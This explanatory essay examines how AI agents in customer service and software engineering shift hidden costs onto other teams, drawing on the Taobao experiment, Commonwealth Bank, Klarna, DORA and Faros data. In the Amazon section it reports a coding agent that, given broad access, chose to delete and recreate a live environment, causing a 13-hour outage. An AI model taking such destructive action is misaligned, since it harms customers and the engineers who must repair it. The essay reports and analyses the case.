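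### Judging managers on wider results

The third remedy is to base part of the sales manager's bonus on the whole firm's profit. The overtime, the returns and the lawsuit then lower the bonus without anyone having to identify or count them.

The effect of tying part of a manager's bonus to the firm's profit depends on the size of that share. Suppose the manager gets 5% of the sales team's profit and 0.5% of the firm's. A change to the agent adds $10,000 to the team's profit and costs other teams $14,000, so the firm loses $4,000. The manager gains $500 from the team's higher profit and loses $20 from the firm's lower profit. The change would reduce the manager's bonus only if the manager's share of the firm's profit were more than two and a half times the share of the team's.

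Bouwens and colleagues built a model of how firms should set this balance, and compared it with what firms do. It starts from an equation for the result of a business unit i:

yᵢ = bᵢaᵢ + μᵢᵢeᵢ + εᵢ + Σⱼ(μᵢⱼeⱼ + ηᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the manager's effort on the unit's own operations (in the earlier section it was the amount of an agent's action), and each bit of that effort adds bᵢ to the manager's result. The manager also puts effort eᵢ into work that affects other units, such as designing a part that another unit will assemble, and each bit of that effort adds μᵢᵢ to the manager's own result. The sum covers every neighbouring unit j that affects unit i. Each bit of a neighbour's effort eⱼ adds μᵢⱼ, and the neighbour also causes random variation ηᵢⱼ. The remaining term, εᵢ, is luck.

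The model therefore separates two effects of a neighbour. The effort effect, μᵢⱼ, depends on what the neighbour's manager chooses to do. The noise effect, ηᵢⱼ, makes the unit's result a less reliable guide to how well its own manager worked. For the warehouse, the agent's general habit of promising next-day delivery would be an effort effect with a negative μᵢⱼ, and the unpredictable week-to-week swings would be noise.

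A firm in the model can pay a manager on firm-wide results (the sum of every yᵢ), on the unit's own result, and on a specific measure such as cost control or project milestones. If the weights on these are α, β and γ, the manager's best choice is

eᵢ = (α + β)μᵢᵢ + αΣⱼμⱼᵢ

The last term contains the effects on all other units, and only α multiplies it, so a manager with no stake in firm-wide results ignores those effects. The specific measure doesn't appear because it rewards only the unit's own operations. But it provides some of the motivation for that work, so the firm can use the other two measures more for work that crosses units.

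Firm-wide profit depends on everyone's luck, so managers want extra pay for the risk when their pay is tied to it. Without that extra cost, a firm would base their pay entirely on firm-wide profit by putting all the weight on α. Stronger outgoing spillovers make firm-wide profit more relevant to a manager's performance but also noisier. Whether the firm should then raise or reduce α depends on how much noise there already is. If the variance of firm-wide profit is 10, a spillover that adds 5 increases it by 50%, and the firm may do best to reduce α. If incoming spillovers have already pushed the variance to 100, adding 5 increases it by only 5%, and the firm should raise α.

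To test this, Bouwens and colleagues used an audit firm's client list to approach 240 business units of listed companies, and interviewed 122 of their managers by telephone. The managers rated how much their actions affected other units, and how much other units affected theirs, on a scale from 1 to 7. Both ratings averaged about 4. The managers also reported the percentage weight their superiors gave to each measure when evaluating them. On average, the unit's own results had a weight of 58%, group or firm-wide measures (including the share price) 30%, and specific measures 13%.

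The weight on firm-wide measures was clearly related to the combination of incoming and outgoing spillovers, but not to either kind when the other was at its average. When incoming spillovers were at their maximum, an increase in outgoing spillovers from the minimum to the maximum was associated with about 50 percentage points more weight on firm-wide measures and 17 more on specific measures, while the weight on the unit's own results fell from 91% to roughly 22%. The model also predicts that firms will raise the weights on firm-wide and specific measures together, each relative to the weight on the unit's own results. Bouwens and colleagues found that pattern (a correlation of 0.43) after allowing for spillovers and the other factors they measured.

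These results are less encouraging for a spillover that goes only one way. The agent gives the warehouse extra work, but the warehouse may have little effect on the sales team. For managers whose units had the most effect on other units and were least affected by them, the estimated weight on their own unit's results was about 83%. For managers in the opposite position, like the warehouse manager, it was 91%. Managers at both ends of a one-way spillover would therefore be judged mainly on their own unit's results.

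The exact percentages are uncertain. The two ratings tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.58), so few managers can have been at these extremes, and the estimates rely heavily on the fitted equations. But an earlier survey had a similar result. In *Decentralization, Interdependence and Performance Measurement System Design*, Abernethy, Bouwens and van Lent (2001) surveyed 78 divisional managers in the Netherlands. They expected firms to rely less on a division's own profit when other divisions affected it, but found that firms relied on it more.

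The 2017 survey shows what firms do, which isn't necessarily what works. It also covers only spillovers that managers knew about, so it would miss one if a warehouse manager blamed the overtime on a busy season. The main model assumes that every μᵢⱼ is zero or positive, so units never harm each other. Bouwens and colleagues say that the main conclusions still hold with some harmful spillovers, but that the predicted effect on the weights reverses as the harm grows. When μⱼᵢ is negative in the equation for eᵢ, a stake in firm-wide profit makes the manager do less of the harmful work, as desired.

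If the harm is large, they think owners would probably reorganise the firm so that one manager bears all of it. Head office can also make the decision itself, and Abernethy and colleagues found that firms delegated less when their divisions depended more on each other. A retailer could similarly have the head of operations approve the agent's delivery promises. But both solutions require the firm to know which teams are involved.

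### Accountability as a reason to look

Wider measures may also help managers find spillovers they don't know about. *The (un)controllability principle* (Zureich, 2023) argues that people focused on a goal notice only information that seems relevant to it, and that a factor they can't control seems relevant only when they are accountable for it. In a decision-making experiment, participants made better decisions when their pay depended partly on factors they couldn't control, even though this weakened their financial incentives. The benefit was greater when those factors were more informative and when participants were more focused on their goals.

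If this carries over to companies, a sales manager with a stake in the warehouse's costs would start reading the warehouse's reports, and might connect the overtime with the agent before anyone thought of billing for it. This seems to me a better argument for wider measures than the direct incentive, which was only $20 in the example above. But the experiment tested individual decisions, and a manager would still need access to the reports and time to read them.

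An AI agent could in principle be judged on a much wider range of results than its manager. The usual objections to judging people on results they can't control are that it is unfair and that they want extra pay for the risk. An agent draws no salary, so the firm owes it no extra pay for that risk. In Bouwens and colleagues' model, a worker who doesn't mind risk should be judged entirely on firm-wide results.

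But noise makes firm-wide profit a poor measure for improving an agent. Suppose the retailer's weekly profit has a standard deviation of $50,000, and the firm wants to detect a $3,600 change by comparing the weeks before and after it introduced the agent. The firm would need about 1,540 weeks on each side, or nearly 30 years, for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the warehouse's weekly overtime cost has a standard deviation of only $1,500, two weeks on each side would be enough to detect a change of the same size there.

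This suggests including the other team's figures directly in the deploying manager's evaluation. Bouwens and colleagues note that, in a firm with more than two units, the best contract would include every unit's results separately, but no firm in their survey included another unit's results separately in a manager's evaluation.

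## Customer-service agents and the work that returns to staff

Customer-service departments already collect many of the figures a firm needs to judge how an AI agent affects other teams. They log calls, complaints, refunds and cancellations, usually under the customer's name. The hard part is linking these records to a request the agent closed a week or a month earlier.

### What can happen to one request

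Suppose a customer's $60 refund from a retailer has failed because the customer's card expired. The customer asks the retailer's support agent why the money hasn't arrived, the agent replies that refunds take up to ten days, and the customer leaves the chat. The customer phones on the eleventh day, and someone on the phone team spends 15 minutes finding the failed payment and asking the finance department to send it again. The support team records a closed request, the phone team records a new call about a refund, and the finance department records a payment to redo, but nothing links the three entries.

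Customers can do several other things, and different teams record them:

| What the customer does | Who records it | How the support team's dashboard counts the request |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | Nobody else | Closed |
| Asks for a person during the chat | Support staff, as time spent on chats | Escalated |
| Leaves, then phones | Phone team, as a new call | Closed |
| Makes a formal complaint | Complaints or legal department | Closed |
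| Asks a card company to reverse the payment | Finance department | Closed |
| Stops buying | Sales team, as lower sales months later | Closed |

A count of closed requests ends with the chat, so it puts satisfied customers in the same category as four kinds of dissatisfied ones.

Escalations are easier to see because they happen within the chat. But counting them leaves out the extra time staff spend reading the conversation and calming a customer who has already explained the problem twice.

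Complaints can arrive much later than a phone call and cost far more. Ivanova (2025) recalls in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Air Canada had to pay a customer after its chatbot made up a refund policy. Because the chatbot had given a clear answer, a dashboard could easily have counted that conversation as a success. Lost customers are the hardest to trace because nobody logs a customer's decision not to come back. The sales team sees lower sales some months later and may well blame its prices.

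### Repeat contact as a measure

The repeat-contact rate is the share of requests after which the same customer returns about the same problem within a set period. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a seven-day period in a study of Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Customers came back after 43% of chats. The rate was just as high in the two weeks before Taobao deployed its agent, when people handled everything, so a high rate alone is not evidence against an agent.

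The measure covers every customer, whereas only 17% of the Taobao chats received a rating. It also counts what customers do, so it doesn't depend on their opinion of chatbots.

Comparing an agent's rate with the staff's rate can be misleading, because agents usually get the easier requests. Suppose staff handle 1,000 requests a week. Customers come back after 20% of the 600 simple requests and 50% of the 400 difficult ones, which makes 320 repeat contacts. The company then gives the simple requests to an agent, and 25% of those customers come back. Staff now handle only the difficult requests, so their rate is 50%, and the agent looks excellent on a dashboard that compares the two. But the agent has added 30 repeat contacts a week, because only 20% of customers came back when staff handled the simple requests.

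A seven-day count would have missed the call from the customer with the expired card, who phoned on the eleventh day. A longer period catches more of these calls, but it delays the result and includes more calls about unrelated problems. The company also has to recognise the same customer in its chat and phone systems, and match a chat labelled "refund" with a call labelled "payment failure".

The repeat-contact rate also falls when customers give up, so a company could lower it by hiding its phone number. Anyone who uses the rate as a guardrail metric (a measure that a change must not worsen) should therefore also check ratings, complaints and cancellations.

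### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, planned job cuts because of a reported fall in calls, but then had to abandon the cuts. The bank had introduced an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June, according to union information in iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot finds out what callers want and passes them to a suitable specialist if necessary. The bank said automating simple queries would let staff concentrate on complex ones.

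In July the bank declared 45 customer-service roles redundant. It said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* gives a very different account, in which union members reported that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed its decision. The 45 employees could stay or leave with a payment.

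The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that, because of this error, the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and promised to review its processes. The statement doesn't mention call volumes, overtime or any fault in the bot.

In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union goes further, reporting that management admitted it hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank conceded calls had risen. Calls probably did rise, but it is unclear by how much, and the union complained that the bank refused to be open about the numbers.

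Even so, the bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. The bank was describing the bot's effect and the union was describing the total. Many other things affect how often customers phone a bank, including interest rates, scams and faults in its app. The invented figures below show two ways in which staff could go from 50,000 calls a week to 53,000:

| | Bot reduces calls | Bot adds calls |
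|---|---|---|
| Weekly calls before the bot | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Change from other causes | +5,000 | +2,000 |
| Change from the bot | −2,000 | +1,000 |
| Weekly calls after the bot | 53,000 | 53,000 |

In the first case the bot is useful, and staff would have had 55,000 calls without it. In the second it makes their work harder, perhaps because callers get a poor answer and phone again. Staff receive the same total in both cases, so rising calls at Commonwealth Bank don't show that the bot caused the increase. To find out, the bank would have needed to compare callers who got the bot with similar callers who didn't.

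The staffing decision was a mistake in either case. A call centre needs enough people for the calls it will receive, and preventing 2,000 calls doesn't free anyone if other causes add 5,000.

The numbers look odd even without a rise in calls. At 38 hours a week, 45 full-time employees work 1,710 hours. If 2,000 fewer calls a week were enough to make them all redundant, each call would have taken about 51 minutes of paid time. Even if breaks, training and paperwork took up half their hours, each call would still have taken about 26 minutes. Unless some of the jobs were part-time or included other duties, the claimed fall in calls would have justified far fewer than 45 redundancies.

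It isn't clear how the bank arrived at 2,000 either. If it counted the calls the bot finished alone, the figure would include calls from people who hung up and tried again. Their repeat calls would appear in the workload of the staff whose jobs the bank was planning to cut.

The episode also shows how a cost can move from one record to another. The bank would have recorded the saving as 45 fewer salaries, while the overtime would have appeared in payroll and the team leaders' time on the phones might not have been recorded at all. According to the union, the people doing the extra work noticed the problem before the managers planning the cuts did.

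### Alibaba's randomised experiment

Alibaba's experiment on Taobao provides much better evidence of cause and effect, because workers were randomly assigned to get the agent or not. Wang and colleagues followed 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Everyone worked as usual for the first two weeks. From 15 to 31 August, 302 workers also supervised an AI agent, while the other 345 worked without one. Alibaba had built the agent in May 2024 using a large language model, so newer systems may do better.

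The agent took only standard requests, such as routine payment questions. These made up 5.8% of all chats in the study. A human supervised each of the agent's chats and could take over at any time. Two monitoring programs could also hand a chat to the supervisor, one if it detected a request that the agent couldn't deal with and the other if it detected signs of frustration. The supervisors handled all their other chats themselves.

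| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests that the agent could take | −16.8% | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.412 |
| Requests left to staff | −1.8% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.091 |
| All chats | −3.2% | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.055 (not significant) |

A manager who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the agent saved time and did no harm. The fall of 0.412 in the top row disappears because it affects so few chats. Multiplying each change in rating by its share of the chats gives

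0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091 ≈ −0.024 + 0.086 = +0.062,

which is close to the measured change of +0.055. The small improvement on requests left to staff is more than three times as large, in total, as the big fall on the agent's requests.

This balance depends on how much work the agent takes. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once standard requests made up more than about 18% of the chats. A firm that tests an agent on a small share of its work could therefore see a reassuring average, expand the agent's use and only then see ratings drop. The benefit to staff might grow as the agent took over more work, so 18% is only a rough guide.

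The experiment found no statistically significant change in repeat contacts, but its results are quite compatible with a modest increase. The 95% confidence interval for standard requests runs from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 5.2 points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis using hourly instead of daily figures, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

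#### When the agent handed over to a person

Staff took over from the agent in 65% of its 11,069 chats. To see what happened in each kind of chat, Wang and colleagues matched every chat with a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish.

| How the agent's chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |
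| Monitoring program found a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Supervisor took over without a prompt | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| Monitoring program found a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |

Wang and colleagues read changes in the logarithm of chat duration as percentage changes, which is accurate only when the changes are small. With the exact conversion, chats with frustrated customers were about 50% longer, and chats the agent finished alone were about 48% shorter.

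When a request was simply too difficult for the agent, staff took over without measurable loss of quality, but the chat took 19.1% longer than if a person had handled it from the start. This was the most common outcome. That figure doesn't measure the extra time staff spent, because it includes the agent's part of the chat and workers typically had about three chats open at once.

Chats with frustrated customers did worst on every measure. A rise of six percentage points over 954 chats means about 57 extra repeat contacts in 17 days. That is a tiny number for Taobao, but only 302 of its roughly 38,000 service workers had the agent during the experiment.

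The agent may not have caused all 57, because the monitoring program picked out these chats after they had started to go wrong. The matched chats began with similar customers and problems, but many of those customers probably never became frustrated. Some of the agent's frustrated customers would have become just as annoyed with a person. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the harm in this group. The overall fall of 0.412 doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing workers whom Alibaba assigned at random.

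The chats that the agent finished alone are more worrying for anyone who relies on a count of closed requests. The monitoring programs had found nothing wrong with these chats, so if anything the comparison should favour the agent. Customers didn't come back more often, but their ratings were 0.858 lower. If the customers who left ratings were typical, these chats account for about two-thirds of the total ratings loss on the agent's chats.

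Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated, because the agent seems to have solved their problems about as often as people did. That is plausible, but some dissatisfied customers may also have given up or shopped elsewhere, and neither would show up as a repeat contact. The experiment didn't measure later purchases.

#### Why staff struggled with frustrated customers

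Workers who took over from the agent sent an average of 8.9 messages when the customer was frustrated, compared with 10.0 when the request had been too difficult for the agent. With frustrated customers, they also asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, but showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think workers tried less hard because they saw little chance of saving the conversation. But the differences are fairly small, and there may have been less left to ask after a long chat.

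The timing of a takeover seems to matter. The monitoring program usually detected frustration late in the chat, whereas supervisors who acted on their own judgement stepped in much earlier. Ratings fell less in the supervisors' chats, and there may have been fewer repeat contacts. But supervisors chose which chats to take over, and may have picked the ones they thought they could still resolve. A firm could test the effect of timing by making the monitoring program hand over earlier in a random half of chats.

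#### Better service on the other chats

Workers gave slightly better service on the requests left to them when they had the agent. These chats were about 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091. Workers also switched away from the chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent relieved workers of some routine work, so they could give more attention to the rest.

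Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on the requests that the agent couldn't take, while the paper describes pay for the agent's requests only in terms of volume. If good ratings on the agent's chats earned workers nothing extra, they had a reason to concentrate on their own chats, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Pay differences wouldn't explain why workers tried less hard with frustrated customers than in other chats they took over from the agent, since the pay was the same for both.

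In this experiment, the same people supervised the agent and handled the other requests, so the harm and the benefit affected the same workers. Wang and colleagues also consider giving supervision to a separate team. Specialists might notice frustration sooner, but they would spend their days with annoyed customers and could lose touch with ordinary service work. The supervising team would also get the low ratings and difficult takeovers, while any remaining benefit would appear in the other team's results, so a manager comparing the two teams might decide that the supervisors were bad at their jobs.

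### Klarna's claims and costs

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has made some of the best-known claims for a customer-service agent. It said in February 2024 that its assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. By May 2025, Klarna was also reporting a 25% drop in repeat issues since the launch, according to CX Dive. In November, CXM (2025) reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved about $60 million.

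Ivanova reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting freelance service staff so that customers could always reach a person, though the company told Fortune that it was still "very much" AI-first.

The drop in repeat issues and the lower quality may both be real. On Taobao, customers whose chats the agent finished alone gave much lower ratings without coming back more often. But a 25% drop since the launch isn't enough to show that the assistant reduced repeat issues, because Klarna may have changed its products or improved its app over the same period.

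Klarna's latest accounts are inconclusive. *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports adjusted spending on customer service and operations of $57 million, up 18% from $48 million a year earlier. Purchases through Klarna also rose by 18%, so this spending stayed at about $1.55 per $1,000 of purchases, but it rose by about 10% per active customer. Before adjustments for items such as share-based pay, spending rose less, from $51 million to $58 million, according to Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

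The assistant may have saved Klarna a lot of money even though costs rose, since Klarna might have spent much more than $57 million without it. Similarly, Commonwealth Bank's bot could have been useful even though calls rose. Klarna's total also includes operations other than customer service, so the accounts don't show how much it spent on freelance staff or on requests that the assistant had already closed.

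## Coding agents and the work that reaches reviewers and on-call engineers

A customer may bring back a job that a support agent left unfinished, but a coding agent's work goes to the people who review, test, release and operate it, some of whom are on other teams.

Suppose an engineer on a retailer's checkout team asks an agent to make the payment page load faster. In 20 minutes the agent writes a change that touches 12 files and passes the team's tests. A senior engineer from another team spends 90 minutes reading it, misses one problem and approves the change, and the release engineers deploy it that afternoon. Three weeks later, during the rush of customers at a midnight sale, the new code sends so many requests to the customer database that the database stops responding. An alert wakes the engineer on call for the database, who spends four hours repairing it. The incident appears in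 the database team's records, where it looks like a result of the sale, and the checkout team's dashboard shows one more merged pull request.

| Step | Who does the work | What usually records it | What grows when changes come too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Agent, directed by an engineer | Merged pull requests, lines of code | Number and size of changes |
| Review | Colleagues, often senior engineers | Time to first review, time in review | The queue, or the share of changes nobody reads |
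| Testing | Automatic tests and testing staff | Pass rate, time in testing | Failed tests, waiting and the bill for test servers |
| Release | Release engineers | Deployments per week, time from code to release | Finished changes waiting to go live |
| Operation | On-call engineers | Incident log | Alerts and repairs |

The reviewer's 90 minutes may not appear in any of these records. Time in review includes waiting, so a change can be in review for three days and get only ten minutes of attention.

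### Why a few more changes can mean much longer waits

Review slows down sharply as reviewers get close to their limit. Suppose they can handle μ changes a week and λ changes arrive at random times. By a standard queueing formula, the average time from submission to the end of review is 1/(μ − λ) weeks. If μ is 100 and λ is 80, review takes a twentieth of a week, or a quarter of a working day. If λ rises to 95, it takes a fifth of a week, or a whole working day. So 19% more changes make review take four times as long, and at 100 changes a week the queue grows without limit. These numbers are rough, because the formula treats the reviewers as one person working through one queue. Agents can also lower μ by submitting bigger changes, which take longer to read.

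Reviewers who have too many changes to review can let the queue grow, read less carefully or approve changes unread. A growing queue delays the deploying team's own changes, so that team's manager soon notices. Careless reviews let the number of merged changes keep rising and leave the on-call engineers to find the mistakes.

### Throughput, change failure rate and rework rate

The best-known measures of software delivery come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group part of Google Cloud since 2018. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) divides them into two groups. The first, throughput, is how many changes get through the system in a given period. DORA measures it by how often a team deploys (releases) software, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how long the team takes to recover from a failed deployment.

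Instability is how often deployments go wrong. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, for example by undoing the change. The rework rate is the share of deployments that a team didn't plan but made because of an incident.

Both instability measures are ratios, so they can improve while the on-call engineers get busier. If a team makes 100 deployments a month and 5% fail, the on-call engineers have five failures to fix. If agents help the team make 200 deployments a month and 4% fail, the engineers have eight failures to fix, which is 60% more, even though the team has become more stable by DORA's definition.

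Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled, and the company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to undo releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). With that many more changes, Spotify would have to cut its failure rate per change by more than half to keep the number of failures from rising.

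### What DORA's survey found

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals worldwide between 13 June and 21 July 2025. It compared people with similar traits, workplaces and processes, and found that those who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput, better code and better products, but also higher instability. In 2024, DORA had estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability, so only the link with throughput has reversed.

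The 2025 effects look modest. DORA plots them on a standardised scale that ends at 0.2, where 0.1 normally means that someone one standard deviation higher in AI adoption reports an outcome a tenth of a standard deviation higher. Of the ten outcomes, AI adoption seems to have its second-largest effect on instability, after people's sense of their own effectiveness and ahead of throughput. Converting these units into extra failures per month would require knowing how much the answers varied.

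DORA found no sign that AI adoption weakened the link between instability and worse products or burnout. It was testing some people's argument that instability matters less if AI also speeds up repairs.

A correlation in a survey can't show that AI caused the instability. Pressure on engineers to release faster may increase both AI use and failures. Teams with unreliable software may also turn to AI to catch up on repairs. DORA adjusts only for the differences between respondents that it measured. Its adoption score also combines how much people rely on AI, how much they trust it and how readily they turn to it, so it doesn't directly measure how much AI-written code their team releases.

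Respondents also can't report harms they never hear about, such as the database engineer's night, and they can misjudge their own work. DORA cites a study by METR, an independent AI evaluator, in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19% while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

The survey also provides little evidence about agents specifically, because 61% of respondents had never let AI work in the background and make changes without direct oversight. Agents have become much more common since then, but DORA has not repeated the survey. DORA (2025) invited people to wait for a 2026 edition. Waydev, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has since discussed a "pause".

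DORA (2026) is a guide to making a business case for AI. Its sample calculation includes a $344,000 loss from downtime, caused by a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6% (InfoQ, 2026). That rise is an assumption in the calculator, so it is not evidence that failures increased.

### What Faros found in company records

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from task trackers, code repositories and incident systems rather than self-reports. Faros sells this kind of measurement, so it benefits when managers worry about problems they can't see. The analysis, dated March 2026, covers about two years, 22,000 developers and more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest.

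| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +33.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Average time in testing | +33.7% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
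| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

The developers' figures improved, but reviewers and on-call engineers had more work. Review time rose sharply while merged changes rose only slightly, as the queue formula would predict if reviewers were already close to capacity.

Faros's most alarming claim, that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If total incidents rose by only 57.9%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. But each developer merged 16.2% more, so the teams would have had to lose about 60% of their developers. If team sizes were steady, the 57.9% and 16.2% increases imply a rise of about 36% in incidents per pull request, which is much closer to the 28.7% for bugs.

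The measures may come from different sets of companies. Averaging percentages could also have inflated the result. If one team goes from one incident to six (up 500%) and another stays at 20, the average increase is 250%, but the teams' combined total rises by only 24%.

Pull requests also grew in size by 51.3%, while bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%. Faros says it intends to examine whether larger pull requests explain most of the decline in quality. If they do, the agents' code may be no worse than what people wrote before, but there is more of it, and on-call engineers would still have 57.9% more incidents a month.

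Faros has no comparison group of teams that kept their AI use low. The quarters of highest use probably came later for most teams, so the figures also include the effects of layoffs, new products and other changes in the meantime. Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so the table would leave out any that stayed the same.

Faros found that the ratio of deleted to added lines of code rose by 861%. Developers may have been replacing poor AI-written code soon after accepting it, or using AI to clear out old code that nobody previously had time to fix. Faros acknowledges that its data don't show which.

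Faros and DORA also disagree about which companies are at risk. DORA concludes that AI amplifies a company's existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering practices offer some protection. Faros found the same deterioration in companies with good practices, and thinks DORA's survey missed it because developers notice their own speed before they notice the consequences. That may be right, but DORA compared different people at one time and Faros compared the same teams at different times, so their results could differ even if developers' perceptions were accurate.

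Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's data by themselves. But the share of AI-generated code that developers accepted rose from 20% in Faros's previous dataset to 60%, and Faros attributes much of the increase to tools such as Cursor and Claude Code applying changes directly as agents. A lot of agents' work is therefore recorded under a person's name.

### Signs of improvement since the spring

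Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. If that is right, the failures should become less common as companies adapt.

Newer data give this some support. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) presented figures from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic builds and tests for software teams, covering more than 22 million runs in August 2026. At the start of the year, developers were struggling with oversized changes and broken builds. By August, the success rate on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken versions sooner.

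Most teams still weren't shipping any faster. On a typical day, 40% more runs were active on branches other than main than in the first quarter, but reviewing and merging that work had not become nearly as easy as starting it. Some of the burden had apparently moved from broken builds to unfinished work. CircleCI's figures can't show whether on-call engineers were better off, because code can pass every test and still bring down a database in production.

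Surveys also suggest that review is the bottleneck. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams surveyed by JetBrains felt pressure on reviews, and Sonar found a "verification bottleneck" among more than 1,100 developers. Neither company is a neutral source, because both sell tools to developers and Sonar's tools check code.

The work of managing and correcting AI output may also be moving from developers to engineering leaders. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that engineering leaders told the software company Atlassian they spent more time on this work than developers did. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week also fell from 68% to 26% in a year.

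Averages can hide large differences between companies. DX, another firm that measures engineering teams, reported growing volatility in change failure rates in the second quarter of 2026. A company therefore can't rely on an industry average to determine whether its own agents are creating work for on-call staff.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's outages show how hard it can be to tell what part an agent played in a single failure. The Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let its Kiro coding agent make changes in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's account of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours.

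Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It said the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The service, Cost Explorer, helps customers track their spending. Amazon called the newspaper's report of a second AWS event "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December incident are compatible. Amazon didn't say in its reply whether Kiro made the change. If it did, the access settings allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the agent chose to do so. Amazon argues, correctly, that the same settings could have caused trouble with any tool or with a person working by hand, but a person with the same access might have picked a less drastic repair. Among other safeguards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which gives some engineers more checking to do.

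A larger dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. A six-hour incident kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common features. The note also listed as a contributing factor new uses of generative AI that still lacked established safeguards. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the note, reported that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

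Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, because the company's systems had let an engineer's error spread too far. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI, although Roytburg cites a CNBC report that a senior executive had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

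Amazon's reply addresses a narrower claim than the note's. It covers a few outages over one week, whereas the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, for example when an engineer types in a setting that an agent recommended. So both documents could be accurate, and the deletion could have been either a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

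Much smaller harms would never be raised at such a meeting. An Amazon developer said in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) that the job now consisted mostly of fixing what AI breaks. This is one person's account. Hours spent on these fixes don't appear in an incident log, because the developer repairs the code before it fails for a customer.

### Why the incident log doesn't settle the argument

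If an incident log has only one field for the cause, whoever fills it in has to choose between "user error" and "AI". In the December case, the incident may not have happened without both. A useful entry would record what the agent did, who allowed it, what access it had and which check should have stopped it, so that readers who disagree about blame don't have to guess at the facts.

The wiki incident is harder to record. The agent gave advice and the engineer acted on it, so the engineer's name would be on the change and a tag for AI-written code would have missed it. To record the agent's role, someone would have had to save its answer or ask the engineer about it soon afterwards.

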